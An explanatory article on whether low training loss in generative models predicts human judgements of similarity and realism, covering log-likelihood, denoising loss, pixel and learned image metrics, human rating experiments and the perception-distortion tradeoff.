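# Does a low training loss mean that people see the output as similar? Loss functions and human perception in generative models

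## What training losses measure and how human judgements are collected

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs, recordings or text, and then produces new items of the same kind. Researchers treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution. For photographs, this distribution gives practically no probability to random static and nearly all of it to images that a camera might record. The model defines its own distribution, and training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to bring that distribution closer to the one behind the data. The trained model then generates an image by drawing one at random from its distribution.

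To guide the adjustment, engineers need a quantity that a computer can calculate repeatedly without human input. They use the training loss, a number averaged over the training data, and train the model to make it as small as possible. People judge the finished outputs by other standards, such as whether a restored photograph looks like the original or whether a portrait could pass for a picture of a real person. How well a low loss predicts these judgements depends on which loss is used and which question people are answering.

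### Three families of loss

The simplest loss measures error against a target. It suits tasks with a right answer for each input, such as recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred copy. Mean squared error, the usual choice, subtracts the output from the target value by value, squares the differences and averages them, so it is zero only when the output matches the target exactly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each of 1,024 pixels), and if each value is off by 5 on the standard scale from 0 to 255, the mean squared error is 25.

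Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model assigns to a real training item x. It falls as the model puts more probability on real data, and computing it requires no target output. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment based on the text before it, and the negative logarithms of these probabilities add up to −log q(x) for the whole text. The same procedure works for images, one colour value at a time.

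Large images have more values to predict than small ones, so researchers usually divide the total loss by the number of values and report bits per dimension. A model that gives equal probability to all 256 levels of each colour value scores 8 bits per dimension, the same as the storage size of an uncompressed file. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the negative log-likelihood in bits equals the number of bits that lossless compression needs on average with a code built from the model. A loss of 4 bits per dimension therefore corresponds to a file half the size of the uncompressed one.

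A model that outputs a continuous density instead of probabilities for whole numbers can raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating density on the integer values that pixels take. The standard fix is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to each value. Theis and colleagues show that the log-likelihood of the noisy data then never exceeds the log-likelihood that the model implies for the original integers.

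Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, train on denoising error. The trainer takes a clean image x₀, draws random noise ε and mixes them:

xₜ = αₜ·x₀ + σₜ·ε

The weights αₜ and σₜ set how much image and how much noise the mixture contains. A network receives the mixture and predicts the noise, and the loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and ε, over all noise levels from barely visible grain to near-total static. Other versions have the network predict the clean image. The two tasks are equivalent, since either prediction determines the other, but their losses differ by a factor of σₜ²/αₜ², which can be derived from formulas in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The same network can therefore have a high or low loss depending on whether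 the error is measured on the noise or on the image.

### Why the lowest possible loss is not zero

Suppose a model predicts tosses of a fair coin but gives heads a probability of 3/4. Its average loss is about 1.21 bits per toss. A perfect model, with heads at 1/2, would still lose exactly 1 bit per toss, because the coin really is unpredictable. Only the remaining 0.21 bits reflect the model's mistake. The same split holds for any data distribution p and any model q:

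average log-loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, a measure of its built-in unpredictability. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all x of p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)). It is the expected extra loss from using the model's distribution q in place of the true distribution p, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes as "strictly a property of the true data distribution". *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) states that even an omniscient predictor has a log-loss above zero, and it calls only the divergence "reducible error".

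Nobody knows the entropy of photographs, and the best available estimates come from extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained image models of many sizes and fitted their losses with the curve L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ and a are fitted constants. They interpreted L∞, the level at which the curve flattens out, as an estimate of the entropy. For web photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, it was 2.20 nats per dimension, or roughly 3.2 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For 8 by 8 pixels, it was 3.12 nats, or 4.5 bits. By these estimates, a model with a loss of 4.6 bits per dimension on the 8 by 8 images is closer to perfect than one with a loss of 3.6 on the 32 by 32 images.

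This interpretation assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that a model of this type could match the distribution exactly given unlimited data and size. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate from the largest models of the time.

Denoising error has a floor too. A very noisy image could have come from many clean images, and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average, which is rarely the image that the trainer started from. The remaining error is the variance of the possible clean images around that average. Xu and colleagues show that it is close to zero when there is little noise and rises towards the variance of the whole dataset as noise increases. It depends on the data and the noise schedule, not on the design of the network. They also give a way to estimate it from a training set, so the gap between a diffusion model's loss and the floor can now be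 measured. They warn that a model that reached the floor for its training set might be overfitting, that is, fitting those images at the expense of new ones.

### Two things that "similar" can mean

People who call an output similar may be comparing it with one particular original or with real examples in general. The first comparison concerns reference similarity, which is how much the output looks like its original. The second concerns realism, which is how well the output could pass for a real example, regardless of its original. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, make the same distinction for image restoration. They call the average measured difference between reconstructions and their originals distortion, and separate it from perceptual quality, which by their definition "has nothing to do with" similarity to any reference.

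A program that restores a damaged portrait of a woman can fail in two ways. It might return her face with a faint grid of compression blocks over it, which everyone would recognise but nobody would mistake for an untouched photograph. Or it might return a flawless photograph of a stranger, which would look completely real but be useless as a restoration. Blau and Michaeli describe an extreme version of the second failure, in which a program ignores its input and returns random natural photographs. Such a program would have the best possible perceptual quality and a very large distortion.

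The losses only partly match this distinction. Error against a target compares each output with one original, so it relates to reference similarity. Log-likelihood compares distributions and relates to realism, if it relates to appearance at all. Denoising error is harder to classify because the network removes noise from particular images during training, but in use it generates new images that have no original to compare them to.

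### How researchers collect human judgements

The most common experiment for reference similarity is a forced choice. The participant sees an original and two altered versions and picks the version closer to the original. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected several hundred thousand such choices online for a dataset called BAPPS. They used small patches of 64 by 64 pixels, partly so that the content of the picture would not influence the decision. People took about three seconds per choice. The researchers also hid pairs with an obvious answer among the real trials to catch participants who were not paying attention.

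A weakness of forced choice is that participants can decide for themselves which kind of likeness counts. One person might judge a red circle closer to a red square, while another might judge it closer to a blue circle. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran a same-or-different test, which has a correct answer. Participants saw the original for one second, a blank for a quarter of a second and the altered version for one second, then reported whether the two were identical. They called 28% of the altered test patches "same", which marks those changes as hard to see. Formulas that predicted the forced choices well also tended to predict these confusions (a correlation of 0.93), so forced choice does seem to measure something stable.

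In rating experiments, participants instead give a grade, usually from 1 to 5, and the average of their grades is the mean opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms standards, has long published rules for these experiments. ITU (2023) refers to a five-grade scale for the quality of television pictures, and ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes absolute ratings, where people grade each item alone, and degradation ratings, where they grade how much worse it is than an original. A mean opinion score can therefore stand for either sense of "similar", and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Some image datasets get their scores from forced choices rather than grades. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (Hepburn, Santos-Rodgriguez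 and Portilla, 2024) describes how the makers of one well-known series ran these choices as a tournament, as in chess, and turned the resulting ranking into scores.

To measure realism, researchers ask people whether images are real or generated. In *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), each participant judges 50 real and 50 generated images one at a time, knowing that the split is even. The score is the percentage of wrong answers, so 50% means that people are guessing. A timed variant shows each image briefly, shortening the exposure after correct answers and lengthening it after mistakes, to estimate how long a person needs to tell real from fake.

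An error rate combines how well people can tell real images from fakes with which answer they tend to prefer. In this study, the face generator StyleGAN reached an error rate of 50.7% with faces of 64 by 64 pixels. Participants mistook 62% of the fakes for real but also took 39% of the real faces for fakes, so they answered "real" about six times in ten for both kinds of face. With faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, from another collection, the best StyleGAN error rate was only 27.6%.

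How well people detect generated images depends on which images they are shown, as well as on the model that made them. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged 20 portraits, half of them real and half from two image generators of mid-2025, and 85% of the answers were right. At about the same time, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported 54% accuracy from 165 users on images chosen to be difficult. The two studies also used different generators, so the selection of images may not explain the whole gap, but neither percentage applies to AI images in general. Accuracy in the portrait study also varied with age, from about 88% for people in their twenties to about 66% for those in their sixties.

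### Why no metric can agree with everyone

Experiments like these are too slow to repeat at every stage of training, and researchers would like a formula, or metric, that predicts the answers. The natural score for it is the share of human votes that it matches. That score cannot reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. If a fraction p of people choose version A and the rest choose B, two people picked at random agree with probability

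p² + (1−p)²

If a fraction p of people choose A and the rest choose B, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1−p)². This gives 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.5 for an even split, and 0.68 for a vote of four to one. Zhang and colleagues put human consistency, measured this way, at 73.9% across their test sets. A metric that matches 69% of the votes is therefore close to human level, and its score does not mean that it is wrong 31% of the time.

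However, the rule gives a typical person's score, not the maximum possible score. After a vote of four to one, a metric that picks the majority answer scores 80%, compared with 68% under the rule. The limit for each question is the larger of p and 1−p. Small panels also inflate the human figure, because p is estimated from the same few votes. If five people tossed coins instead of looking, the rule would still give them an average consistency of 60%.

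Judgements of realism have the same limit. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) cites a model that predicted human realism judgements with 66% accuracy, the same rate at which the human raters agreed with each other. One way to address this is to drop the assumption that each question has a single right answer. Hepburn and colleagues object that a majority vote treats a unanimous decision the same as a near-tie, so they ask how well a metric predicts the proportion of people who choose each version.

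### The best that any observer could do

For real-or-fake tests theory supplies a limit of another kind. Imagine an ideal observer who knows exactly how often every possible image occurs among real images, p(x), and among generated ones, q(x). An image arrives, with even odds of being real or generated. The observer's best policy is to answer "real" when p(x) is larger and "generated" when q(x) is larger. Adding up the chances of being right over all images gives the formula that Blau and Michaeli use:

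probability of success = 1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum over all images of |p(x) − q(x)|. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, so the observer is right half the time by chance, and 1 when they have no image in common, so the observer is always right.

Human observers cannot beat this figure because they face the same decision with less information. However a person decides, they answer "real" or "generated" for each image, perhaps partly at random, and the ideal observer always gives the answer with the better odds. The limit assumes that images are drawn at random and judged one at a time. Someone who saw a thousand outputs together might notice the same face recurring, and hand-picking the images changes the distribution being tested.

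People usually fall short of the limit. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models that accept images on nearly all of the same portraits. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, against 85% for the adults. Rearranging the formula shows that TV is at least twice the success rate minus 1. The human result alone therefore implies a distance of at least 0.70 between the real and the generated portraits, and the machine's result raises that lower bound to about 0.86. These figures are rough, because they come from 198 images and the model's accuracy varied by several percentage points depending on the labelled examples it saw first. They still suggest that the pictures differ in ways most people miss.

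If the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is small, no human can tell their samples apart much better than chance. But TV may still be large when humans do no better than chance. A success rate of 54% in a balanced test, for example, is compatible with any TV from 0.08 to 1.

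## Pixel error, structural similarity and learned distances between two images

A formula for reference similarity takes an original and an altered copy and returns a single number. The simplest is mean squared error (MSE). Engineers often convert it to decibels and call the result the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller error. Suppose one program adds 10 to every value in a photograph, while another adds 10 to or subtracts 10 from each value at random. Every squared difference is 100 in both copies, so both have a mean squared error of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB. The first copy looks slightly brighter than the original, and many people would miss the change unless they saw the two side by side, but the second copy has grain all over it.

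The scores are equal because squaring removes the sign of each difference and averaging removes its position. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would turn the pictures into static without changing the error between them.

Because mean squared error is an average, it can also be low when a small area is badly wrong. In a colour photograph of one million pixels, 15 pixels could flip from black to white, enough to blot out an eye in a small face, and the mean squared error would still be below 1 (48.1 dB).

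Shifts cause the opposite problem, a large error between images that look alike. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white. The error reaches its maximum of 65,025, yet the pattern looks the same. Theis and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection. They cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each photograph, moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and checked whether the original window was still the closest match by pixel distance. In one of their examples, a shift of two pixels made a different photograph the closest match. Researchers often print the nearest training images next to a model's samples to show that the model is not copying, but a model that had stored slightly shifted training images could pass that check.

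Zhang and colleagues note that blurring, unlike a shift, changes the look of an image a lot but the squared error only a little. Models trained on squared error tend to produce blurry images.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, say that the measure performs poorly on visual signals and ask engineers to reconsider whether it should be their preferred criterion. But they do not ask anyone to abandon it or to switch blindly to a particular replacement. Squared error is easy to calculate, and an image with zero error is always identical to the original, which is not true of some other measures.

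### How visible an error is

Whether people notice an error depends partly on how fine it is. Psychologists measure this by showing striped patterns and lowering the contrast until the stripes disappear. People can see the faintest contrast when there are a few stripes per degree of visual angle (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). Much finer stripes need far more contrast to be visible. This relationship is called the contrast sensitivity function. The random grain in the example above looks finer from farther away, so it can be obvious at reading distance and invisible from across the room, although the mean squared error is 100 in both cases.

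Whether people notice an error also depends on what surrounds it. Strong detail hides errors of a similar scale in the same place, an effect known as masking, so grain that stands out against a clear sky may disappear in gravel. The subject matters too, and *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025) observes that people are sensitive to changes in faces and text but not in textures such as grass or fur.

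An obvious way to improve on squared error is to weight each difference by how visible it is. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, trace such metrics back to the 1970s and note that they rely on simplified models of early vision and have trouble with errors that everyone can see. For example, you can't predict whether people will find heavy grain worse than heavy blur from the faintest grain they can see.

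### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes a different approach. It assumes that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, so it compares local patterns instead of adding up visible errors. A program slides a small window over both images and calculates three terms at each position:

l = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

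c = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

s = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here x is the window in the original and y is the same window in the copy. The term l compares their brightness, using the means μₓ and μᵧ. The term c compares their contrast, using the standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ. The term s compares their structure, using the covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. SSIM for the window is the product l·c·s, and the score for the image is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical images.

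SSIM gives different scores to the two copies from the earlier example. In a window with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, using the standard constants, adding 10 to every value gives a score of 0.995, because contrast and structure are unchanged and the brightness term falls only slightly. Adding or subtracting 10 at random gives about 0.90. The formula also reproduces masking. The same random change gives 0.43 in a nearly flat window, with a standard deviation of 3, and 0.98 in a busy one, with a standard deviation of 50.

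A little algebra shows where this behaviour comes from. If the two windows have the same mean, and C₃ is half of C₂ as usual, the formula reduces to

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

SSIM is then squared error divided by the local contrast, with the sign reversed. Dosselmann and Yang compared the two measures statistically and algebraically, and likewise found them much more closely related than is usually assumed.

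SSIM has the same problem with shifts because it compares each window with the window at the same position in the other image. When the stripes move by one pixel, the covariance becomes negative and the score falls almost to −1, the lowest possible value.

### Learned distances

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), from Zhang and colleagues, compares two images using the internal values of a neural network instead of their pixels. The network is usually an image classifier such as AlexNet, which was trained to name the main object in a photograph. Each layer of the network produces a stack of maps, called channels, and each channel records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. Each value in a later layer also depends on a larger area of the image, so a shift of one or two pixels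 changes it less.

To compare two images, a program runs both through the network and collects the maps from several layers (five for AlexNet). At each position in a layer, the channel values form a list of numbers, or vector. The program scales every vector to length 1, which keeps the mixture of patterns at that position and discards their overall strength. It then subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, squares the results and adds them up. Finally, it averages over all positions in the layer and sums over the layers:

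d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the two scaled vectors at position (h, 𝓌), wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. A distance of zero means the features match.

The weights come from human choices. For each original with two altered versions, a small extra network uses the two distances to predict which version people chose. Training adjusts the channel weights (1,152 for AlexNet) to improve the prediction, while the classifier stays fixed. Weights cannot be negative, because a bigger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two images. About half of the AlexNet weights ended up at exactly zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% of those in the last. The simple features in the first layer were evidently the least useful for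 predicting people's choices.

### What 484,000 choices showed

Zhang and colleagues collected the choices in BAPPS, their dataset of small image patches, to compare these metrics. They altered some patches with 20 basic operations, such as noise, blur, shifts and JPEG compression, and with 308 combinations of them. They altered others with 96 small neural networks that left flaws typical of generated images. A separate group of patches came from real programs that enlarge photographs, sharpen video, add frames to video and colour black-and-white pictures. Participants made about 484,000 forced choices, two per question in the training set and five per question in the test sets.

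The table gives the percentage of human votes that each metric matched. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Artificial distortions | Outputs of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| HDR-VDP, a model of error visibility | 67.1 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| AlexNet before any training | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
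| LPIPS with AlexNet, learned weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People's agreement with one another | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM and the visibility model did no better than squared error overall, but features from a trained network did better by about six votes in a hundred. This improvement did not require training on labelled photographs, since networks trained to solve image puzzles or generate images scored about 68%.

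The learned weights helped mostly on the kinds of distortion they had been fitted to. Retraining a whole network on the human choices made this pattern stronger. After retraining, the larger network VGG matched 81.4% of votes on artificial distortions, almost the human figure, but only 64.0% on the outputs of real programs, which was lower than the score of AlexNet's equally weighted features.

The result also depends on the mix of distortions. On TID2013, an older set of distorted photographs, FSIMc, a hand-designed metric related to SSIM, did at least as well as the AlexNet features. Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from the shifts and warps in BAPPS, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

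In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) put the maximum score on BAPPS at about 80%, which a metric would reach by always agreeing with the majority of human raters. LPIPS scores about 10 points below that maximum and 4 points below a typical person.

### Why better classifiers can give worse distances

Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that are good for recognising objects also tend to be good for predicting similarity. Kumar and colleagues tested whether replacing AlexNet, which dates from 2012, with a more accurate classifier would therefore improve the metric. Across 722 networks, they found that higher accuracy helped only up to a point. The networks that best matched human choices classified only 20 to 40% of test images correctly, and beyond that range agreement fell as accuracy rose.

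A standard 18-layer network with 52% accuracy matched 68.5% of people's votes, while a more modern network with 66% accuracy matched 67.2%. A six-layer network reached 69.1%. Stopping a 50-layer network after its first few passes through the training data raised its score from 68.2% to 69.7%. One small network that was stopped early and used a modified distance reached 70.2%, as good as the best networks trained on the votes.

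The cause of this effect is still unknown. Kumar and colleagues found that the low-scoring networks were no less sensitive to distortions, which counts against the explanation that good classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise because a blurred dog is still a dog. They also tried comparing averages over the whole image, using only the best layer, and training on fewer kinds of object. Training on fewer kinds of object narrowed the gap between shallow and deep networks, but none of the three changes removed it. The effect is modest. The networks' scores ranged from 65.0% to 69.7%, so even the worst of them beat squared error.

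Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested the role of the training loss more directly. They kept the network and the data fixed and trained on a mixture of two log-likelihoods, that of the correct label given the image, which trains a classifier, and that of the image itself, which trains a generative model. They trained 11 versions, ranging from a pure classifier to a pure generative model, and compared them with people on BAPPS and five other tasks. On each task, the version closest to people was a mixture, often one with roughly equal weights. At least for this type of network, learning to model images does not by itself produce the features that best match human judgement.

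### Texture

LPIPS still compares features position by position, so it works poorly on textures such as grass, gravel or fur. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of grass, a heavily compressed copy, and a different patch of the same lawn. People rate the other patch as better than the compressed copy, because it looks like the same grass and has no flaws. But PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all give the compressed copy the better score, because its blades are in the same places as in the original.

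Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), a metric by Ding and colleagues, compares the two images in two ways for each feature map. The first uses only the map's average over the whole image, which stays about the same if, for example, blades of grass change position. The second uses the covariance between the two images' maps, as in SSIM, so it is sensitive to position. They combined the two comparisons in a weighted sum, choosing the weights to match human quality ratings and to keep the distance small between patches of the same texture.

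To test whether averages capture the look of a texture, they started from a random image and adjusted it until its 1,475 averages matched those of a photograph. The result looked like the photographed texture, although its pixels were different. DISTS works less well when a picture contains both texture and objects. In *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021) object that DISTS takes its measurements over the whole image, and propose a version that first estimates which regions are texture.

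### Pose, layout and the number of objects

BAPPS and the texture tests cover flaws and fine detail, but not the differences between two good photographs of similar scenes, such as a dog facing left and a dog facing right. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called NIGHTS to cover these differences. The image generator Stable Diffusion made 100,000 groups of three images, each group from a single prompt such as "an image of a" followed by the name of an object or scene. The images in a group differ in pose, viewpoint, layout, colour or the number of objects. Participants chose which of two images was more like the third.

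The researchers repeated the question with new participants over ten rounds and dropped a group as soon as anyone disagreed. About 20,000 groups remained, averaging seven unanimous votes each. On this set, PSNR matched 57.1% of people's choices, SSIM 57.3%, LPIPS 70.7% and DISTS 86.0%. DINO, a large network trained on unlabeled images, matched 90.1% without further training.

DreamSim joins the features of DINO and two other large networks into one list and measures the angle between the lists for two images. After the researchers adjusted a small share of the networks' parameters to fit the NIGHTS choices, DreamSim matched 96.2% of the votes in the test set. The researchers also removed parts of the images and found that its results depended more on foreground objects than on backgrounds. Mirroring the original made little difference.

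DreamSim's 96.2% on NIGHTS is not comparable with the 70% that LPIPS reached on BAPPS, because the researchers removed from NIGHTS the four-fifths of cases on which people disagreed. On BAPPS, DreamSim scores about 68%, no better than LPIPS. NIGHTS is also a poor test for faces, which appear in less than 0.5% of its images because Stable Diffusion often drew people badly. Scores can also vary between laboratories. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.4% for LPIPS on NIGHTS, almost six points above the original figure.

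### When people want to know in what respect

Most images are alike in some ways and different in others. For example, three pictures might show a golden retriever in a park, with the dog lying down only in the first, an overcast sky only in the second and orange trees only in the third. The odd one out is the first picture when comparing pose, the second when comparing lighting and the third when comparing trees. A metric that gives one number for each pair of pictures gives the same answer in every case, so it can be right for only one of the three comparisons.

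Wang and colleagues collected about a million votes on sets of three images like these. Participants picked the odd one out for a named aspect, such as lighting or pose, and also overall. Guessing would match 33.3% of the votes. People agreed with one another 67.5% of the time, while LPIPS matched 46.2% of the votes and DreamSim 50.5%. When the question was which image looked most different overall, DreamSim matched 65.1%. Much of its disagreement with people on this test therefore arises because users can't specify which aspect it should compare.

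### Small changes that fool a metric

Metrics that use neural networks are vulnerable to images designed to fool them, and none of the scores so far come from such images. Chang Ortega and colleagues note that patterns too faint to see can fool standard image classifiers, and LPIPS takes its features from such classifiers.

The weakness comes from the large number of pixel values. Suppose a feature is the sum of all 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour patch, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If every value changes by one level at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the feature typically moves by about 111. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change to match the sign, the feature moves by 12,288. Both changes have the same squared error and are practically invisible. Real networks are more complicated, but a program can calculate the most damaging direction for each pixel, so two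 images that look identical can end up far apart by these metrics. Researchers have developed several variants of the metrics to resist such attacks and ordinary shifts.

The opposite failure, a small distance between images that look different, matters more for a training loss. Ding and colleagues tested for it by starting with random noise and changing it step by step to reduce its distance from a photograph. With squared error, this ends at the photograph. Using LPIPS recovered most of the picture but left visible flaws, and using GMSD, which compares only changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, failed badly. The distance had fallen far below its starting value in every case. DISTS avoids the problem by including the pixels themselves among its features, so that two different images never have identical features.

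Sargent and colleagues describe the same problem in image compression. A compression program trained on a perceptual distance can learn to make errors that the metric doesn't detect, and the score then improves more than the picture does.

### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which accept images and answer in text, can also be used to predict human choices. Sargent and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an original image and two altered versions. They asked it to describe the images, point out flaws and then rate which version was closer to the original. They repeated the question with the order reversed to cancel any preference for the first or second position. With no training on the task, the model matched 69.4% of the human votes on BAPPS. LPIPS, a far smaller model from seven years earlier, scored 69.6% on the same test, and people agreed with one another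 74.0% of the time.

An advantage of such a model is that a user can name the aspect to compare. In the odd-one-out test by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 55.5% of the votes and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.4% when rating the images in pairs, both ahead of DreamSim. When the models were given all three images at once, as the participants had been, they matched 57.6% and 62.0%. The researchers also trained a smaller open model on their collection of votes. It matched 64.7% while still rating pairs, close to the 67.5% rate at which people agree.

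*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision-language models with people on contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. No model matched people consistently on all three. Claude gave the most consistent answers, but a GPT model agreed best with people's overall preferences, so a model's judgements may be consistent and still differ from people's. Agreement was generally better when the images differed more.

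In the 2026 results, how often the metrics matched people's votes also depended on the type of image. Wang and colleagues tested the metrics on the outputs of 17 programs not used in training. Some of these programs reconstruct a scene from photographs and render it from a new viewpoint, so their outputs all show the same scene from the same position and differ mainly in sharpness and detail. On these images, LPIPS matched 96.9% of the votes, as many as any newer system. Other programs edit a photograph according to an instruction, which can change one object and leave the rest as it was. On these edits, LPIPS matched 62.2% of the votes and the newly trained model matched 72.5%. Across all 17 programs, the new model was 10 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with one another.

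## Why the most accurate reconstruction does not look the most real

Squared error, SSIM and LPIPS all compare an output with a known original. A restoration program has the originals during training, but in use it receives only the degraded image, which many different originals could have produced. For example, a program that enlarges a photograph fourfold in each direction must turn every pixel into sixteen, and many arrangements of hair or leaves would fit. The program must produce a single output, and the one with the lowest average error often does not look like a real photograph.

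### Why squared error produces blur

Suppose a pixel in the original was either black (0) or light grey (200), with even odds, and nothing in the degraded image helps to decide between them. A guess of 0 is right half the time and off by 200 the other half, so its average squared error is 20,000. A guess of 100 is always wrong, but its error is only 10,000. For any uncertain value X and any guess g,

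average of (X − g)² = variance of X + (g − mean of X)²

Only the last term depends on the guess g, and it is zero when g is the mean. Squared error adds up over pixels, so the same result holds for whole images. In denoising, for example, the image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that fit the degraded one, each weighted by its probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean.

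An average of sharp images is blurred because their details are in different places. If a sharp edge between black and white is equally likely to be at any of ten neighbouring positions, the average has nine columns of grey that get lighter in steps of 10%. Blades of grass that could be anywhere average out to plain green.

Avoiding averages does not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli added noise to small black-and-white images, one in eleven of them blank and the rest handwritten digits. The posterior mean was blurry and grey. Choosing the single most probable original always gave a sharp image from the collection. But as the noise increased, this method returned more and more blanks, because a blank was far more common than any one of the 54,000 digit images. The outputs as a group therefore contained far more blanks than the originals did.

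### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict also arises with measures other than squared error. In their setting, X is an original image, Y is its degraded version, and X̂ is the output a program produces from Y alone. Distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ is any measure of difference that is zero for identical images. They measure realism by a divergence d(p, p̂), such as the total variation distance, between the distribution p of real images and the distribution p̂ of outputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and lower values mean more realistic outputs.

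Their first theorem applies when some degraded images could have come from more than one original and only one program achieves the lowest distortion. In such cases, that program's outputs cannot reliably follow the distribution of real images. They might match it in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change in the images or the degradation can break the match. A loss used at several noise levels, or for several tasks, therefore can't guarantee realism in all of them.

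The proof relies on the fact that the best output for a given degraded image depends only on which originals could have produced it, not on how common such images are. If night scenes became more common and daytime scenes rarer, the best program would stay the same. For its outputs to match real images after every such shift, it would have to pick at random among the possible originals, in proportion to their probability. But a program with the lowest distortion can pick at random only among outputs that tie for the best score. Always picking the same one would score equally well, so the best program would not be unique.

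A second theorem covers the case where several programs tie for the lowest distortion. Ties can occur when Δ compares network features, because different images can have the same features. In a tie, at least one of the programs produces outputs that do not follow the distribution of real images, so reaching the lowest distortion still does not guarantee realism.

To describe the compromises between the two goals, Blau and Michaeli define

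P(D) = the smallest d(p, p̂) that any program can reach with distortion of at most D

P(D) never rises as D increases, because a looser limit on distortion only adds programs to choose from. For most common divergences, the curve is also convex, so it is steepest where distortion is lowest. When a program's error is already close to the minimum, making it slightly more accurate makes its output much less realistic. Near the highest level of realism, even a small further gain in realism requires a large loss of accuracy.

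These results hold for any distortion measure Δ, so a better perceptual distance can weaken the tradeoff but cannot remove it. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs, using six distortion measures that included SSIM and a distance between network features. They scored realism with NIQE, a formula that does not need the original image. No program had both the lowest distortion and the best realism under any of the six measures. That could also mean that nobody had built such a program yet, so the theorems are stronger evidence for the tradeoff than this comparison.

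The comparison also showed that accuracy and realism can improve together until a program gets close to the limit, where they start to conflict.

### A worked example

The trade-off between accuracy and realism is easy to calculate if we use a single number instead of an image. Let X be drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The program receives Y = X + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise, also with variance 1. The table shows five possible outputs.

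| Output | Variance of the output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between the posterior mean and the rescaled output, 0.604·Y | 0.73 | 0.521 |
| Posterior mean rescaled to variance 1, Y/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Random draw from the plausible originals | 1 | 1.0 |
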